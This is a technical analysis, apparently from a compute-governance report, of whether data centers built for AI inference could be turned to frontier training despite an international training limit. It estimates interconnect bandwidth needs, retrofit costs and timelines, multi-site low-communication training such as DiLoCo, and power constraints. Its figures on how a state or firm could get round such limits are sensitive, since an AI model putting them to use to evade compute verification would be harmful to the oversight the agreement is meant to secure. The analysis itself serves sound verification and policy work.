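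The number of chips designed mainly for inference will probably grow much more. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that shipments of custom chips, which companies like Google and Amazon design for themselves, will rise from 7.2 million in 2026 to 15.3 million in 2027. Their share of all high-end accelerator shipments would rise from 46% to 59%, passing GPUs for the first time. Many of these will be training chips, such as the TPU 8t and Trainium3. DIGITIMES expects Google to ship 8 million custom chips in 2027. If half were inference versions, they would make up about 15% of the world's high-end accelerator shipments, and all of them could still be used for training.

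A ban on frontier training might speed up the move to inference-only hardware even if the agreement didn't require it, since buyers would have less reason to pay for training ability. But the chips already in use would be replaced slowly. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so many of the general-purpose accelerators that companies bought in 2026 could still be running in 2030.

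## Network links inside a data center

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on the same model, and they need fast links between them to do this efficiently. Serving can work with slower links, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data. But many large serving facilities have fast links, because operators now spread one big model over dozens or hundreds of chips. A site with weaker links could still train, but more slowly, and its owner could add a better network for a fraction of what the chips cost.

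### Three tiers of links

The fastest links join accelerators inside one server or rack. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other GPUs in its server, counting both directions, according to the hardware notes in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Nvidia's newer racks extend such links to 72 GPUs. In Microsoft Azure's GB300 racks, these links carry a combined 130 terabytes per second.

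The back-end network connects the racks, or the servers in older designs. An H100 usually has its own back-end adapter, which carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second in each direction, a ninth of the speed inside the server. NVIDIA calls the back-end network the scale-out network and considers it critical for training in which many copies of a model learn from different data.

The front-end network carries requests, answers and stored files, usually over Ethernet, and has far less capacity per chip than the back-end network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that each server in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had eight GPUs, eight back-end adapters and one adapter for storage.

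### One training step

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its developer published both the layout of the training run and its timings. The model has 671 billion parameters, or 685 billion with an auxiliary module. It is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces computation, but a token's experts may be on several different servers.

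DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links inside the server, which Nvidia made to satisfy export rules. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 groups and spread the experts in each group over 64 GPUs. A full set of experts therefore took up 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster held two sets.

Each training step processed about 63 million tokens. At each of 58 layers, the GPUs sent every token's activations to the servers that held its chosen experts, then collected the results. When a group of layers finished, its GPUs passed the activations to the GPUs holding the next group. The backward pass repeated this traffic in reverse. At the end of the step, the GPUs that held copies of the same weights combined their gradients, and the optimizer updated the weights.

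The published sizes imply that each server sent about 2,100 gigabytes of expert traffic per step, about 110 gigabytes between groups of layers, and 10 to 25 gigabytes of gradients, depending on their precision. Expert traffic was the largest part even though DeepSeek had limited each token to experts on four servers.

These exchanges are large and frequent. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* counts 116 in one forward pass. At 50 gigabytes per second, an exchange of 200 megabytes takes 4 milliseconds, so 116 of that size take nearly half a second. DeepSeek reports that communication would have taken about as long as computation, but its engineers overlapped almost all of the communication with computation by having the GPUs compute on one slice of data while they exchanged another.

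The whole step took 19.9 seconds. Even with a strong network, each GPU performed only 4.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, less than half the rate the MIRI draft assumes for an H100.

### One inference request

A 2,000-token prompt enters through the front-end network as about 4 kilobytes, at two bytes per token. The accelerators process the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and cache intermediate results so that they don't have to recalculate them for each new token. They then generate the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. The answer, also only a few kilobytes, leaves through the front-end network.

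Traffic on the back-end network depends on how the operator has arranged the model. If the whole model and the cache stay in one rack, there is almost none. Many operators run prefill and decoding on separate machines, so the cache must move between them. For a model of DeepSeek's type, *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the cache at 70 kilobytes per token, so the 2,000-token prompt produces 140 megabytes of cache.

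Spreading a mixture-of-experts model's experts over many servers adds much more network traffic. DeepSeek's smallest decoding unit had 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert on each GPU. Based on the sizes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, each generated token moved about 11 megabytes between GPUs, compared with roughly 9 megabytes between servers for each token in training. Smaller units also rely on the back-end network. *Communicate the Change* (2026) found that with experts spread over four servers, each token went to 2.73 of the other three servers on average.

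### Checking the gradient calculation

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the traffic of training and inference as part of testing whether capping these links could prevent training. It starts with a model of 671 billion parameters, whose gradients, at two bytes each, total 1.342 terabytes per step. A unit holding one copy of the model must both send and receive that amount, which with a 10-second step is 1.3 × 10^11 bytes per second each way.

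The inference estimate assumes that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. A unit of 72 GPUs then needs 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second, about 93,000 times less.

The multiplication is correct, and most of the inputs are reasonable. Using DeepSeek's 19.9-second step would halve the training figure, while storing gradients in 32 bits, as DeepSeek did, would double it. On inference speed, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that each H100 handled about 6,500 input tokens or 2,800 output tokens per second in tests by the team behind the serving software SGLang.

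Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta. They got 131 gigabytes per second for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference in a unit of 128 H100s, a ratio of 1.5 million. Their gap is wider mainly because they assumed about 310 tokens per second per GPU.

The assumption about sharding, or how the operator divides a model among chips, matters more. The training figure is for a unit that holds a complete copy of the model. A GB300 rack could hold one, since conventional training of this model needs about 11 terabytes before activations and the rack has 37 terabytes of fast memory. An eight-GPU H100 server can't, because its 640 gigabytes are too little even for the 8-bit weights. DeepSeek's servers each held a small part of the model and exchanged few gradients, but their expert traffic averaged 108 gigabytes per second. The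 estimate of about 10^11 bytes per second therefore holds for both layouts, because of gradient traffic in the first and expert traffic in the second.

The inference figure is less robust, because it assumes that only tokens enter or leave the unit. If all 72 GPUs did prefill at 10,000 tokens per second and sent the cache to another unit, they would send 50 gigabytes per second, more than a third of the training figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their experiments ignored such caching. Decoding across DeepSeek's 40 servers could need even more bandwidth. At the 22,300 output tokens per second that LMSYS measured per server, each server would send around 245 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as in training. The gap of five orders of magnitude therefore applies to self-contained racks but not to the busiest serving systems.

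### What serving facilities have installed

DeepSeek served its model on an H800 cluster with the same kind of back-end network that it used for training. It also had a commercial reason to want fast links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that adapters at 50 gigabytes per second limit decoding to 67 tokens per second for each user, while rack-scale links at 900 gigabytes per second would in theory allow 1,200. An operator that wants quick answers from a mixture-of-experts model therefore needs fast links even if it never trains a model.

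Microsoft's GB300 cluster for OpenAI can be used for both inference and training. Buck describes it as purpose-built for inference in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 4,608 GPUs, each with 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth between racks, twice the usual figure for an H100. Microsoft says the network lets customers train very large models on tens of thousands of GPUs, so converting this cluster to training would need no new cables.

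Microsoft has also built a cheaper network for inference only, around its own Maia 200 chip. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) explains that the design saves power and money by having no separate scale-out network. Each chip still has 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction, 28 times that of the H100's back-end adapter, though some of it goes to direct links within groups of four chips. The network joins up to 6,144 chips, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

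At the MIRI draft's rates, one such group would reach the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours but would need two years to reach 10^27. The lack of links between groups would therefore do little to stop a run from exceeding the legal limit, but it would slow a frontier run considerably.

Google separates its training and inference hardware further. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a back-end network called Virgo that can connect more than 134,000 training chips. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company set Virgo's bandwidth to suit training trillion-parameter models. The inference version, the 8i, works in pods of up to 1,152 chips. With 1,024 chips active, a pod is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s and would take more than four days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 12 years to reach 10^27. The speed of the links between inference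 pods is unclear. Google describes Virgo as a network for the training chips, while StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes the two versions as sharing a fabric.

Chinese operators often serve models on H20s with lower-bandwidth networks. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an H20 server has four back-end adapters, while an H800 server has eight of the same speed. The system in *Think Before You Grid-Search* has four adapters at half that speed. Operators still use the back-end network heavily, since LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) includes a setup that spreads experts over 32 accelerators. Because the H20 is slower at arithmetic, an H20 server with four full-speed adapters has more than three times the back-end bandwidth per unit of compute of an H800 server.

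There seems to be no public count of serving sites without a back-end network. Such sites are probably most common where each model fits in a single server, as many image generators and smaller language models do. Research machines that a training ban pushed into serving would keep their training networks.

### How training slows as bandwidth falls

A rack of 72 GPUs might hold a complete copy of the 671-billion-parameter model, compute for 10 seconds per step and exchange 1,342 gigabytes of gradients in each direction. The exchange time in seconds is 1,342 divided by the rack's bandwidth to other racks in gigabytes per second. If the GPUs wait for the exchange to finish, they run at 10 ÷ (10 + exchange time) of their speed with unlimited bandwidth. If they could compute throughout the exchange, they would lose no speed until it took longer than 10 seconds. The speed of real systems falls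 between these two cases.

| Links between racks | Total for 72 GPUs, each way | Exchange time | Training speed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s per GPU, as in the GB300 cluster | 7,200 GB/s | 0.2 s | 98–100% |
| 400 Gb/s per GPU, as in H100 servers | 3,600 GB/s | 0.4 s | 96–100% |
| 4 × 200 Gb/s per eight GPUs, as in the thinner H20 system | 900 GB/s | 1.5 s | 87–100% |
| 1 × 400 Gb/s per eight GPUs, as in DeepSeek's storage network | 450 GB/s | 3 s | 77–100% |
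| A tenth of that | 45 GB/s | 30 s | 25–34% |
| A hundredth of that | 4.5 GB/s | 5 minutes | about 3% |

Utilization is each of these shares multiplied by the utilization the chips achieve with unlimited bandwidth, which is assumed to be 50% in the MIRI draft. Training barely slows until the links are much slower than a normal back-end network. If communication overlaps perfectly with computation, the threshold is about 15 gigabits per second per GPU, roughly 1/27 of the bandwidth of an H100's network adapter. Below that, training speed falls almost in proportion to bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart describe the same effect for Llama, where a one-minute exchange would make training about ten times slower.

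Sites with eight-GPU servers are more vulnerable to weak back-end links than sites with large racks, because traffic between a model's experts has to cross those links too. In DeepSeek's training run, communication already took about as long as computation, so halving the bandwidth might have halved the run's speed. An operator with weak links could choose a different layout or a model with fewer experts, but would probably still lose more speed than an operator with large racks.

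Ten seconds per training step is a fairly demanding assumption for a frontier run. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would last long enough for a million steps of that length, and DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 240,000 steps. A bigger model would span several racks, and each rack would exchange its own share of the gradients.

The assumption is far too lenient for the legal limit. A model like DeepSeek-V3 reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 64,000 training steps. To finish in the theoretical minimum of 10,000 seconds (about three hours), the site would have to complete each step in 0.16 seconds, but exchanging gradients takes 0.37 seconds per step even with 400 gigabits per second per GPU. The run would therefore take between six and ten hours. Spreading each copy of the model over several racks would recover some of that time, because each rack would then exchange fewer gradients.

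### Adding a back-end network

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that a conventional network with three layers of switches costs about $7,500 per accelerator. DeepSeek's two-layer design costs about $4,400 but joins at most 16,384 GPUs. In a test on 2,048 GPUs, the cheaper design didn't slow training. Steps took 19.93 seconds, compared with 19.95 seconds on the standard layout.

At those rates, the operator of a site with 100,000 accelerators would pay $440 million to $750 million. That is 14% to 24% of the cost of the chips, which would be $3.1 billion at the MIRI draft's price for H100s. The lower figure assumes that the operator builds several separate networks and joins them with lower-bandwidth links. Servers without suitable adapters would also need them.

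The three-layer version would need about 7,800 switches and 300,000 cables. Most of the longer cables would be optical, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. In an article on clusters of 100,000 H100s, SemiAnalysis explains that these optical parts become extremely expensive as operators add layers of switches. Many sites therefore consist of "islands", with fast links inside each one and slower links between them.

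It is harder to estimate how long the work would take, and these figures are rough. If a technician can install and test 50 cables a day, a crew of 200 would need six weeks to do 300,000. Finding faulty links and tuning the software might take another two to four weeks. The retrofit would therefore take two to two and a half months if all the parts were on site, or between five months and a year if the switches and optical parts took three to nine months to arrive. If the back-end network had already been built and then unplugged, the operator would avoid the wait for parts and most of the cabling.

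A site with 72-GPU racks would need much less network bandwidth. One 400-gigabit adapter for every eight accelerators would allow at least 77% of full speed in the example above. This network would need about 37,500 cables and cost around $94 million at the three-layer price, or 3% of the cost of the chips. A crew of 50 could install the cables in three weeks. Some sites may already have this much bandwidth in their front-end networks, though switches sized for occasional file transfers might not handle every server sending at full speed.

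The full retrofit makes sense only if the existing links are poor. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 H100-equivalents nearly four months at full speed. If the retrofit takes five months, starting immediately on the old network is faster if that network allows at least 43% of full speed. For an 11-month retrofit, the threshold falls to 26%. For a run at the legal limit, waiting for the retrofit would not help at almost any site with large racks, because even with one 400-gigabit adapter per eight GPUs, the 64,000 exchanges would take a little over two days in total.

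## Joining several data centers into one training run

The largest AI data centers could do a frontier training run alone, so pooling matters most to a state or firm whose chips are spread over smaller sites. At the MIRI draft's rates, Colossus 2 would complete 10^27 FLOP in about eight days, but it holds less than 5% of the world's running AI compute. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks probably average between 140,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents, and a site of average size would need two to three months for the same run. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia would need nearly five months. Roughly half of all AI compute is outside the tracked sites, much of it presumably in smaller ones.

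Dedicated fiber can link data centers fast enough for them to train as if they were one. Over ordinary links, they have to exchange data much less often, which changes how the model learns and can make it slightly worse.

### Campuses joined by dedicated fiber

Companies already train across several buildings. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centers. Microsoft has linked campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier, and lets several sites work on a single training job. Microsoft used separate sites partly because land and power were easier to find that way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes using the same network to move different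 AI workloads among the sites as needed. An operator with such a network would have little to build before a multi-site run.

Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites combine their gradients after every step, as racks do within one data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what this would take in an extreme case, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each step lasts about five seconds. Light covers the 4,800 kilometers in only 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes most of another 200 milliseconds, over links that carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

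The exchange therefore adds at most 5% to the training time, and less if the chips keep computing while it happens. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Actual spending may be much higher. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, though these presumably cover more than one training network.

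A smaller run needs far less bandwidth. On Epoch AI's assumptions, one pair of fibers carries about 51 terabits per second each way. The gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cross it in 0.2 seconds, while each of DeepSeek's training steps took 20 seconds. Even a model ten times larger would need only a few pairs.

Getting the fiber could still take a long time, because new routes need permits in every place they cross. A party in a hurry would have to use cables already in the ground. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the United States has vast amounts of unused "dark" fiber, but it may not run between the data centers being joined.

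### Training apart and averaging the results

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for conventional training, which combines gradients after every step. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed at Google DeepMind. The operator divides the chips into groups, usually one per site. Each group starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data, then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The software averages these changes across the groups and uses the average as if it were a gradient to update a shared model.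 Each group then copies the new weights and starts again.

Exchanging once every 500 steps instead of at every step reduces communication 500-fold. In the original experiments, eight groups training this way did as well as eight that combined gradients at every step. But the groups' models diverge between exchanges, and averaging good models does not always produce a good one. The loss (the model's prediction error) tends to rise with the number of groups and the time between exchanges.

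Later versions reduce waiting as well as traffic. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the link is never idle for long and doesn't have to carry everything at once. Other methods round the changes to a few bits or send only the largest ones, and save the remainder for a later exchange.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates the bandwidth needed to train a 671-billion-parameter model. Conventional training needed 687 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. For the same utilization, DiLoCo needed 72 with 100 steps between exchanges, less than a fifth of what a single H100's back-end adapter carries, and 28 with 300 steps.

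Each group still normally has to hold the whole model. Training a trillion-parameter model takes the memory of at least 200 H100s, so a very small site can't take part by itself. Several small sites could share one copy, but splitting a model this way forces them to exchange large amounts of data frequently (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*).

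### Results so far

Google's tests are the most relevant to converting commercial data centers, because Google used its own sites and chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of connection. In a simulation with eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

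Unlike the original DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't make the groups wait for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that eight groups matched conventional training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse.

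Two further tests covered situations that a hurried conversion would probably involve. In the first, half the groups had an older type of TPU, and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When each group continued at its own speed, this rose to 100%, with about the same benchmark scores. In the second test, extra groups joined and left during the run. Doubling the number of groups for half of the computation cut the total time by 25%, which is what perfect scaling would give. An operator could therefore start a run on a few sites and add others as they became free.

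Smaller companies and volunteers have trained models over the public internet. The table shows the main pre-training runs that have published results, with training compute calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Groups | Training compute | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 82% |
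| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | not reported | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | not reported |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 94.5% |

The improvement between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B came mostly from compression. INTELLECT-1's groups trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for more than 8 minutes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. Each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits. This made each exchange 146 times smaller, and because the groups exchanged data only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

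Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 70B, but it scored lower on some other tests. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 on almost twice as much. Consilience shows that a run over the internet can also go badly. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, although its developers used a different method and were still training it.

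Work from 2026 has mostly been at smaller scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 16 separate GPUs. Exchanging only the experts each GPU had trained cut communication by up to a third. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports better utilization than DiLoCo on slow links in tests on models of up to a billion parameters.

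All of this is far below the frontier. Covenant-72B used half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, and about 1/2,000 as much as a 10^27 FLOP run would need. Microsoft's Atlanta site alone could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. At that rate, it would finish a run the size of Covenant-72B in about 45 minutes.

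### Whether these methods will reach the frontier

Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in decentralized training, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no core technical obstacle remains. Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology but doubts that internet projects will gather enough chips this decade. The largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, the decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the networks could run out of willing participants before then.

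That doubt matters little for a government or company that already controls the data centers. According to *Agora* (2026), conventional training assumes fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Volunteer networks have none of these. An owner pooling its own sites would still have stable hardware under one operator and many identical chips. It would have to give up only the fast links, so the important question is how much this would reduce model quality at frontier scale.

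The increase in loss from splitting training into groups has so far shrunk as models have grown. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, training with eight groups had a 3.9% higher loss than conventional training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion, the loss was 0.3% higher with four groups and slightly lower with two. Even small increases take a lot of compute to offset. According to the paper's scaling law, making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes about 26% more compute, and making up for 0.3% takes about 6% more.

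Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for a model near frontier size. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. It extends the trend to 10,000 groups and gets a sixfold penalty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training over ordinary 100-megabit connections and estimated that it would cost about three times as much as training in one place, with efficiency falling as the number of groups grew. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which had at most 16 groups. If the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow, both estimates are too high.

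Training the same large model twice on the same data, once at a single site and once divided among eight or more groups, could settle how well pooling over ordinary links works. The model would need at least a few hundred billion parameters and 10^25 FLOP of training. A gap in loss below about 0.3% would mean that pooling works nearly as well as dedicated fiber, while a gap of 2% would mean that pooling takes about 50% more compute. The lack of such a divided run so far isn't strong evidence against the method, because frontier companies can afford fast networks and have had little reason to try it at that scale.

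### What efficiency to assume

The estimates below compare pooled sites with a single well-connected data center that has the same chips. The estimates for dedicated fiber add a small allowance for faults to Epoch AI's 5% delay. Those for ordinary links assume that the chips compute 95% of the time, as in Covenant-72B, and then subtract the loss of model quality. For up to ten sites, the lower end is based on Epoch AI's penalty and the upper end on Google's better results. The figure for a hundred sites is mostly extrapolation.

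| Sites and links | Efficiency to assume | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 large campuses on dedicated fiber | 90% | 85–95% |
| Two to four large sites on ordinary data-center links | 85% | 70–95% |
| Eight to ten large sites on ordinary data-center links | 70% | 60–90% |
| About a hundred sites on ordinary links | 40% | 25–60% |

Sites of different sizes can work together, but small ones may not be worth including. If the efficiency penalty grows with the number of sites as Epoch AI estimates, an extra site helps only if it has at least a fifth of the average capacity of the sites already in the run. With eight sites averaging 100,000 H100-equivalents, a ninth with 50,000 would add 6% to the computing power and reduce efficiency by about 2%. A ninth with 5,000 would add less than 1% and reduce efficiency by the same 2%, so the run would go faster without it.

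A figure of 70% is therefore reasonable for a pool of about ten large but unequal sites. Ten campuses with the average capacity of Huawei's in Inner Mongolia would complete 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks, or 16 days with dedicated fiber.

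## Power delivery and cooling

A site with suitable chips and links can train only on as many chips as its electrical supply can run. Training draws more power than inference on the same hardware, so some serving sites have more chips than they could run at full speed in a training job. Converting one of these sites might waste between a tenth and a quarter of its computing power. Training also makes a site's power demand swing by tens of megawatts, which can disturb the grid, though software can smooth out most of this. Cooling is seldom a problem unless the operator also installs denser racks.

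### How much power inference and training draw

An accelerator often reaches or exceeds its rated maximum power, which is 700 watts for an H100, while processing a prompt (prefill). Generating the answer (decoding) takes much longer but draws less power, because it needs little arithmetic.

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured the power use of both training and inference. They ran open models on servers with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, and compared the results with power records from a large cloud provider's clusters. The study is often called POLCA, after the power-management system it proposes.

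| Measurement in production clusters | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak draw, as a share of the supply | 97% | 79% |
| Headroom at the peak | 3% | 21% |
| Largest jump within two seconds, as a share of the supply | 37.5% | 9% |
| Usual pattern | Swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small variations |

A single server's peak power draw is about the same in training and inference. Inference clusters have more power headroom because requests arrive at different times, so some servers are in prefill while others are decoding, and their peaks rarely coincide. In training, thousands of chips do the same work at the same moment, so their peaks add up.

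*Lit Silicon* (2025) describes training as using nearly all the power provided and inference as leaving plenty unused. According to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), decoding on Nvidia's B200 generation draws a steady amount of power below the chip's limit. An operator that decodes on separate machines can cap those machines' power and use the saved power elsewhere.

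The 21% figure may be out of date, since it comes from A100s in 2023. AI agents now send requests at all hours, which probably flattens the daily cycle, and operators have become better at keeping chips busy. A modern serving site could therefore have less headroom than the one in the study. If so, its operator would have had less room to add machines, and the site would lose less in a conversion.

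### Oversubscription

Power oversubscription means installing more equipment than the supply could feed if all of it ran at full power at once. It suits inference because that almost never happens. The operator gets more computing out of the same grid connection, which matters when new connections take years.

Patel and colleagues used six weeks of power records from the summer of 2023 to simulate a row of 40 servers, and found that the operator could add 30% more. Demand, which had peaked at 79% of the power limit, would then sometimes reach about 103%, so their system slows some GPUs before demand exceeds the limit. When demand reaches 80% of the limit, the system lowers the clock speed of GPUs doing low-priority work, such as summarizing documents. At 89%, it slows that work further and, if necessary, slows high-priority work a little. In the simulation, low-priority work lost less than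 2% of its throughput and high-priority work lost none.

The same row would peak at 126% of its power limit if every server were training. Circuit breakers would soon trip at that load. A main switchboard may trip after 60 seconds at only 15% over its rating (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*). The operator would have to switch some machines off or limit the power of all of them.

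Converting only some of the machines puts less strain on the power supply. Based on the POLCA figures, each tenth of the machines moved from inference to training raises the site's peak draw by about 2.3% of its supply. Ordinary power management already handles increases of this size by slowing low-priority work.

Operators don't generally publish how far they oversubscribe. The 30% figure comes from a simulation of a cluster that ran only inference, so it is probably near the high end for large AI sites. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which Meta can use for inference or training. Its engineers planned the power supply around pre-training because it is more demanding than inference, and they allowed for only 8% oversubscription. Converting such a site to training would reduce its computing power very little.

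The same is true of research clusters that switch to serving customers because of a training ban, since they would keep the power supply built for training. The loss from oversubscription therefore occurs mainly at sites designed for inference from the start.

### What capping costs

An operator can limit each GPU's power through software, which slows the GPU. Speed usually falls by less than power does. In Patel and colleagues' tests, lowering the clock speed cut peak training power by 22% for two of the models and reduced their speed by only 10%.

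Meta's projections for the GB200 are similar. Lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would cut its power use by 17% and its training speed by 5%. A limit of 900 watts would cut power use by 25% and speed by 12%. Meta's engineers decided that the site would get more computing from more GPUs at lower power than from fewer at full power, and they initially set the limit at 960 watts. After measuring the installed machines, they raised it to 1,020.

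Deeper caps reduce performance more. The GB200's memory speed stays the same down to about 1,000 watts but is 15% lower at 800. A cap also limits only the GPU's power, while processors, network equipment and other parts keep drawing theirs. In the production cluster that Patel and colleagues examined, GPUs accounted for about 60% of server power. If the other 40% stayed constant, cutting total server power by 23% would require cutting GPU power by 38%, well beyond what either group tested in training.

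Power caps also have to be even, because in conventional training all the chips wait for the slowest one, and a single overloaded panel can slow the whole run. Meta's Dimmer software averages each power device's draw over seven seconds and gradually lowers the limits once the draw approaches 97% of capacity. It spreads the reduction over all the racks on that device, avoiding the largest jobs where possible. New limits take effect in less than a second. The equivalent command in older cloud systems could take up to 40 seconds, according to Patel and colleagues, but an operator planning a conversion would set the caps before starting the run.

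The power supply inside a building is uneven too. At the Meta site, the average switchboard had about 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% of switchboards had less than 50. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5% to 10% of the site's power unused. Moving AI racks to better-supplied parts of the building would mean re-laying much of the fiber, which they consider impractical.

### Synchronized power swings

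Most large training jobs have moments when many chips wait for data, even when engineers overlap communication with computation, as DeepSeek did. Power draw falls during the wait and jumps back up when computation resumes.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds. If 71,000 H100s did this together, demand would drop by about 40 megawatts. On a 100-megawatt site, that is about 40%, close to the 37.5% jump that Patel and colleagues found in production.

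Power dips further when the chips pause to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the run restart after a fault. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) explains that power drops steeply during these pauses and shoots up again tens of seconds later. Inference doesn't produce similar patterns, so a site that has only served customers may never have had to handle them. The difference could also help inspectors recognize training from a site's power records.

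The low-communication methods described earlier would help a little. The chips within each group still train in step, but groups at different sites draw on different parts of the grid. If the groups don't wait for each other, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, their dips in power draw should also coincide less often.

#### Harm to equipment and the grid

The frequency of the power swings matters as much as their size. Power systems have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the power variation in one large training job occurred between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz).

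Long transmission lines between regions have natural frequencies below 1 hertz, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 hertz. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies from about 7 hertz to above 100, and prolonged vibration at those frequencies can cause metal fatigue or break a shaft. The main frequency band in Choukse and colleagues' data is below the turbine shaft range, but that band changes with the model and how the operator runs it.

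Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only when its operator shut the unit down. The disturbance was about 200 megawatts at its source and caused no serious disruption, but the largest training jobs could produce bigger swings.

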